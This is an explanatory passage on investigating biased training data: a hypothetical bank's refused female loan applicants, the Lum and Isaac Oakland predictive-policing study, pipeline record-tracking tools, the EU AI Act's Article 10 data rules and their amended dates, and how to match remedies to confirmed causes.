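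The documents may exist without reaching the people who use the data. Fabris and colleagues call this sparsity and distinguish it from opacity, where the documentation itself is poor. To describe each dataset, they read papers that used it, followed the references and searched for official websites. They also contacted dataset creators and other experts, and 79 people sent feedback on the descriptions. An investigator can do the same for one dataset in far less time, and asking its creators may be the quickest way to find an unpublished rule.

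Independent reviewers can reassess old cases. The bank could remove the applicants' sex from the 200 women's files, mix them with men's files and ask experienced lenders from elsewhere to assess them. If the lenders approved nearly all the women, the files alone wouldn't justify the refusals. However, the original officers may have known something they didn't write down, and the lenders may share the officers' prejudices. A file may also still reveal the applicant's sex if it mentions maternity leave or a husband's job.

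Later outcomes are often better evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the applicant. But the bank can't observe how a woman would have repaid a loan it never gave her. Zhu and colleagues warn that loan data can lack repayment histories for the people most likely to default. Other lenders' records may fill part of the gap, although the women who found a loan elsewhere may have been the safest borrowers among the 200.

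The bank could also lend to some new applicants it would normally refuse. If it approved 50 women who work part-time and have good histories, and 48 repaid, it would have strong evidence that such women are usually creditworthy. This still wouldn't prove that the earlier 200 were, since they may have worked at a factory that was about to close and the new applicants may not.

### Drug records and drug use in Oakland

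Surveys can provide an outside measure when no one can check individual records. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used a survey to examine police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The police had recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two groups of mostly poor, non-white neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Either drug crime was far more common there, or the police were far more likely to hear about it or look for it there.

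These explanations make different predictions about drug use. Lum and Isaac estimated the number of drug users in each small area of Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, and differences in the number of users came mainly from population density. The police records were therefore a poor guide to where people used drugs.

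They then ran a published crime-prediction algorithm from the company PredPol on the police data. The extra policing it recommended would have affected Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. This result is hypothetical, because the Oakland police had not used the algorithm this way.

The survey is imperfect because some people conceal drug use and a national survey may not describe one city well. Lum and Isaac reply that people have more reason to hide drugs from the police than from health researchers. Their method would also miss a neighbourhood whose residents used far more drugs than similar people elsewhere. But even if drug use in the heavily policed areas were ten times as high as elsewhere, that would explain only a small part of a 200-fold difference.

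In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the research group HRDAG, Lum answers another objection, that the estimates show where drug users live but people may commit drug crimes elsewhere. She replies that most drug use happens indoors, often at home, and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession. Her reply is weaker for the other 35%, which included selling. She also explains that what the article called arrests included reports that didn't lead to an arrest. This makes the comparison slightly different from the one the article described, but the problem remains because reports also depend on where police patrol and who calls them.

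The survey alone can't show whether patrols or residents' calls caused the difference. Lum and Isaac say the balance between the two is unknown and probably varies with the type of crime. Patrol schedules and emergency call records would be the next sources to check.

PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and said that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether software or human analysts chose the locations (The Markup, 2021). Their study compares the software with the analysts, but it doesn't test the police records. If the analysts relied on the same records, both could send officers to the wrong places.

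A model's predictions can also bias the data collected later. In a simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to its data. The algorithm then predicted crime in the places it had already chosen with increasing confidence. An investigator who used these new records to confirm the old ones would be counting the same bias twice. The bank has a similar problem if its officers see the model's recommendation before they decide.

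### Following records through a pipeline

Before training a model, developers usually run their data through a pipeline, a series of programs that combine files, remove records, fill in blanks and convert values. A record-tracking tool gives each row an identifier and logs what every step does to it. The investigator can then trace a suspicious value back to the step that produced it.

Suppose the bank's officers approved the 200 women but used a special code for loans with a guarantor. The pipeline didn't recognise the code and left the decisions blank. The next step replaced blanks with the most common decision, which was "refused". Tracking the women's decisions would reveal the fault:

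| Step | Approved | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Convert the codes | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| Fill in the blanks | 300 | 700 | 0 |

The open-source library mlinspect does this kind of work for Python pipelines. It maps the steps in the code and checks whether any step greatly changes a group's share of the data, even if the code has already dropped the column that identifies the group. That check alone would miss the bank's fault, because there are 1,000 women at every step. The investigator would also have to compare decisions by sex. A later tool from the same line of research, mlwhatif, reruns a pipeline with some steps changed, which helps show how much a particular step matters.

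A changed proportion isn't necessarily a fault. A bank that removes business loans from the training data for a personal-loan model may remove more men than women for a good reason. The tool can identify the step that changed the proportion, but someone who knows the step's purpose has to judge whether the change is a fault.

Zhu and colleagues instead plant systematic errors to test how badly a suspected fault could damage the finished model. Their program treats the pipeline as a black box, so it needs no access to the individual steps. The test helps an investigator decide which suspicions to pursue, but it can't show that the fault occurred.

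Record-tracking tools can't recover anything that happened before the first file they read. If the bank's branch software had already turned the approvals into refusals, or if the officers were prejudiced, the first file and every later step would show 300 approved women and 700 refused ones. The tools also miss edits made by hand outside the tracked code. If the pipeline has no faults, the search therefore narrows to earlier events, and the investigator needs case files, people's accounts or an outside measure to examine them.

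### When no records of the origin survive

If nobody can establish where the data came from, the investigator should report the subset, its responsibility and the causes that remain possible. Choosing the most familiar cause would make a guess look like a finding. Correcting the labels would be especially risky, because later users of the data couldn't tell the corrections from real observations.

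The investigator can still work out what each cause would imply. At the bank, the women were creditworthy if the cause was prejudice or a software fault, but most weren't if it was the unrecorded risk. Evidence about repayment could therefore show how the model should treat such women even if nobody learned whether an officer or a program was to blame. Knowing which was to blame would still matter for compensating the women and preventing it from happening again.

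If even that evidence is missing, the bank shouldn't use the 200 decisions to refuse applications automatically. It could have people assess similar applications until it has collected repayment data with a known origin. This costs more than deleting the records, but after deletion the model's predictions for these applications would only be extrapolated from other applicants. If the meaning of a column is missing, as with borrowers' sex in the German credit data, the investigator should stop drawing conclusions about that attribute.

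### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Developers have to address how the data were collected, where they came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected. They also have to cover preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, and state what they assume the data measure. At the bank, this would include the assumption that "refused" means "would not have repaid", which is wrong if prejudice or a software fault caused the refusal.

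The article also requires developers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law leaves the practical method "completely undefined". Developers must address the data's origin, but the article doesn't prescribe a test for choosing between rival causes.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys from 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. It falls under Annex III, so a European bank has until December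 2027 to comply.

Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. Developers who follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, and the others were still in development.

The amendment also makes some bias checks easier. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, allows developers of high-risk systems to process specially protected personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These data include ethnic origin and health, but not sex, so the bank wouldn't need this exception to compare men with women.

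### Choosing the remedy

Pradhan and colleagues argue that developers need to know the source of a bias because no single method of reducing it suits every situation. Deleting the 200 refusals would close the bank's gap whatever had caused them, but a confirmed cause usually calls for something else:

| Confirmed cause | Remedy | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values | Correct them and repair the process | Restore the approvals and fix the software |
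| Accurate records of unfair decisions | Change the target | Predict repayment instead of officers' decisions |
| Missing or unrepresentative records | Collect the data again | Add the joint loans filed under husbands' names |
| Sound records | Leave them alone | Keep the refusals and add the missing risk to the table |

The bank should use the original letters or payment records to correct values, rather than flip every label in the subset. If the program altered only 180 of the 200 decisions, flipping all 200 would create 20 new errors. The test data need the same corrections.

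Health systems can change the target from cost to illness because they have data on both, but the bank can't change its target as easily because it has no repayment records for the women it refused. A model trained only on the repayments of approved applicants would have to estimate how part-time women repay from data on part-time men and full-time women. The bank would need outside repayment data or new loans to check that estimate. Changing the target also wouldn't help the women the bank has already refused, so it should reconsider their applications.

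Collecting new data will help only if the filing rule changes, because the old rule would leave out the same people again. Reweighting can't replace the missing records, because the existing records include no approved part-time women.

If the refusals were sound, deleting them would lead the model to approve women who were likely to default. But if the bank kept the records without adding a column for the employer, the model would go on refusing every part-time woman with a good history, including those with secure jobs. Adding that column would let the bank refuse people because of the factory's closure, and apply the same rule to the men who worked there.
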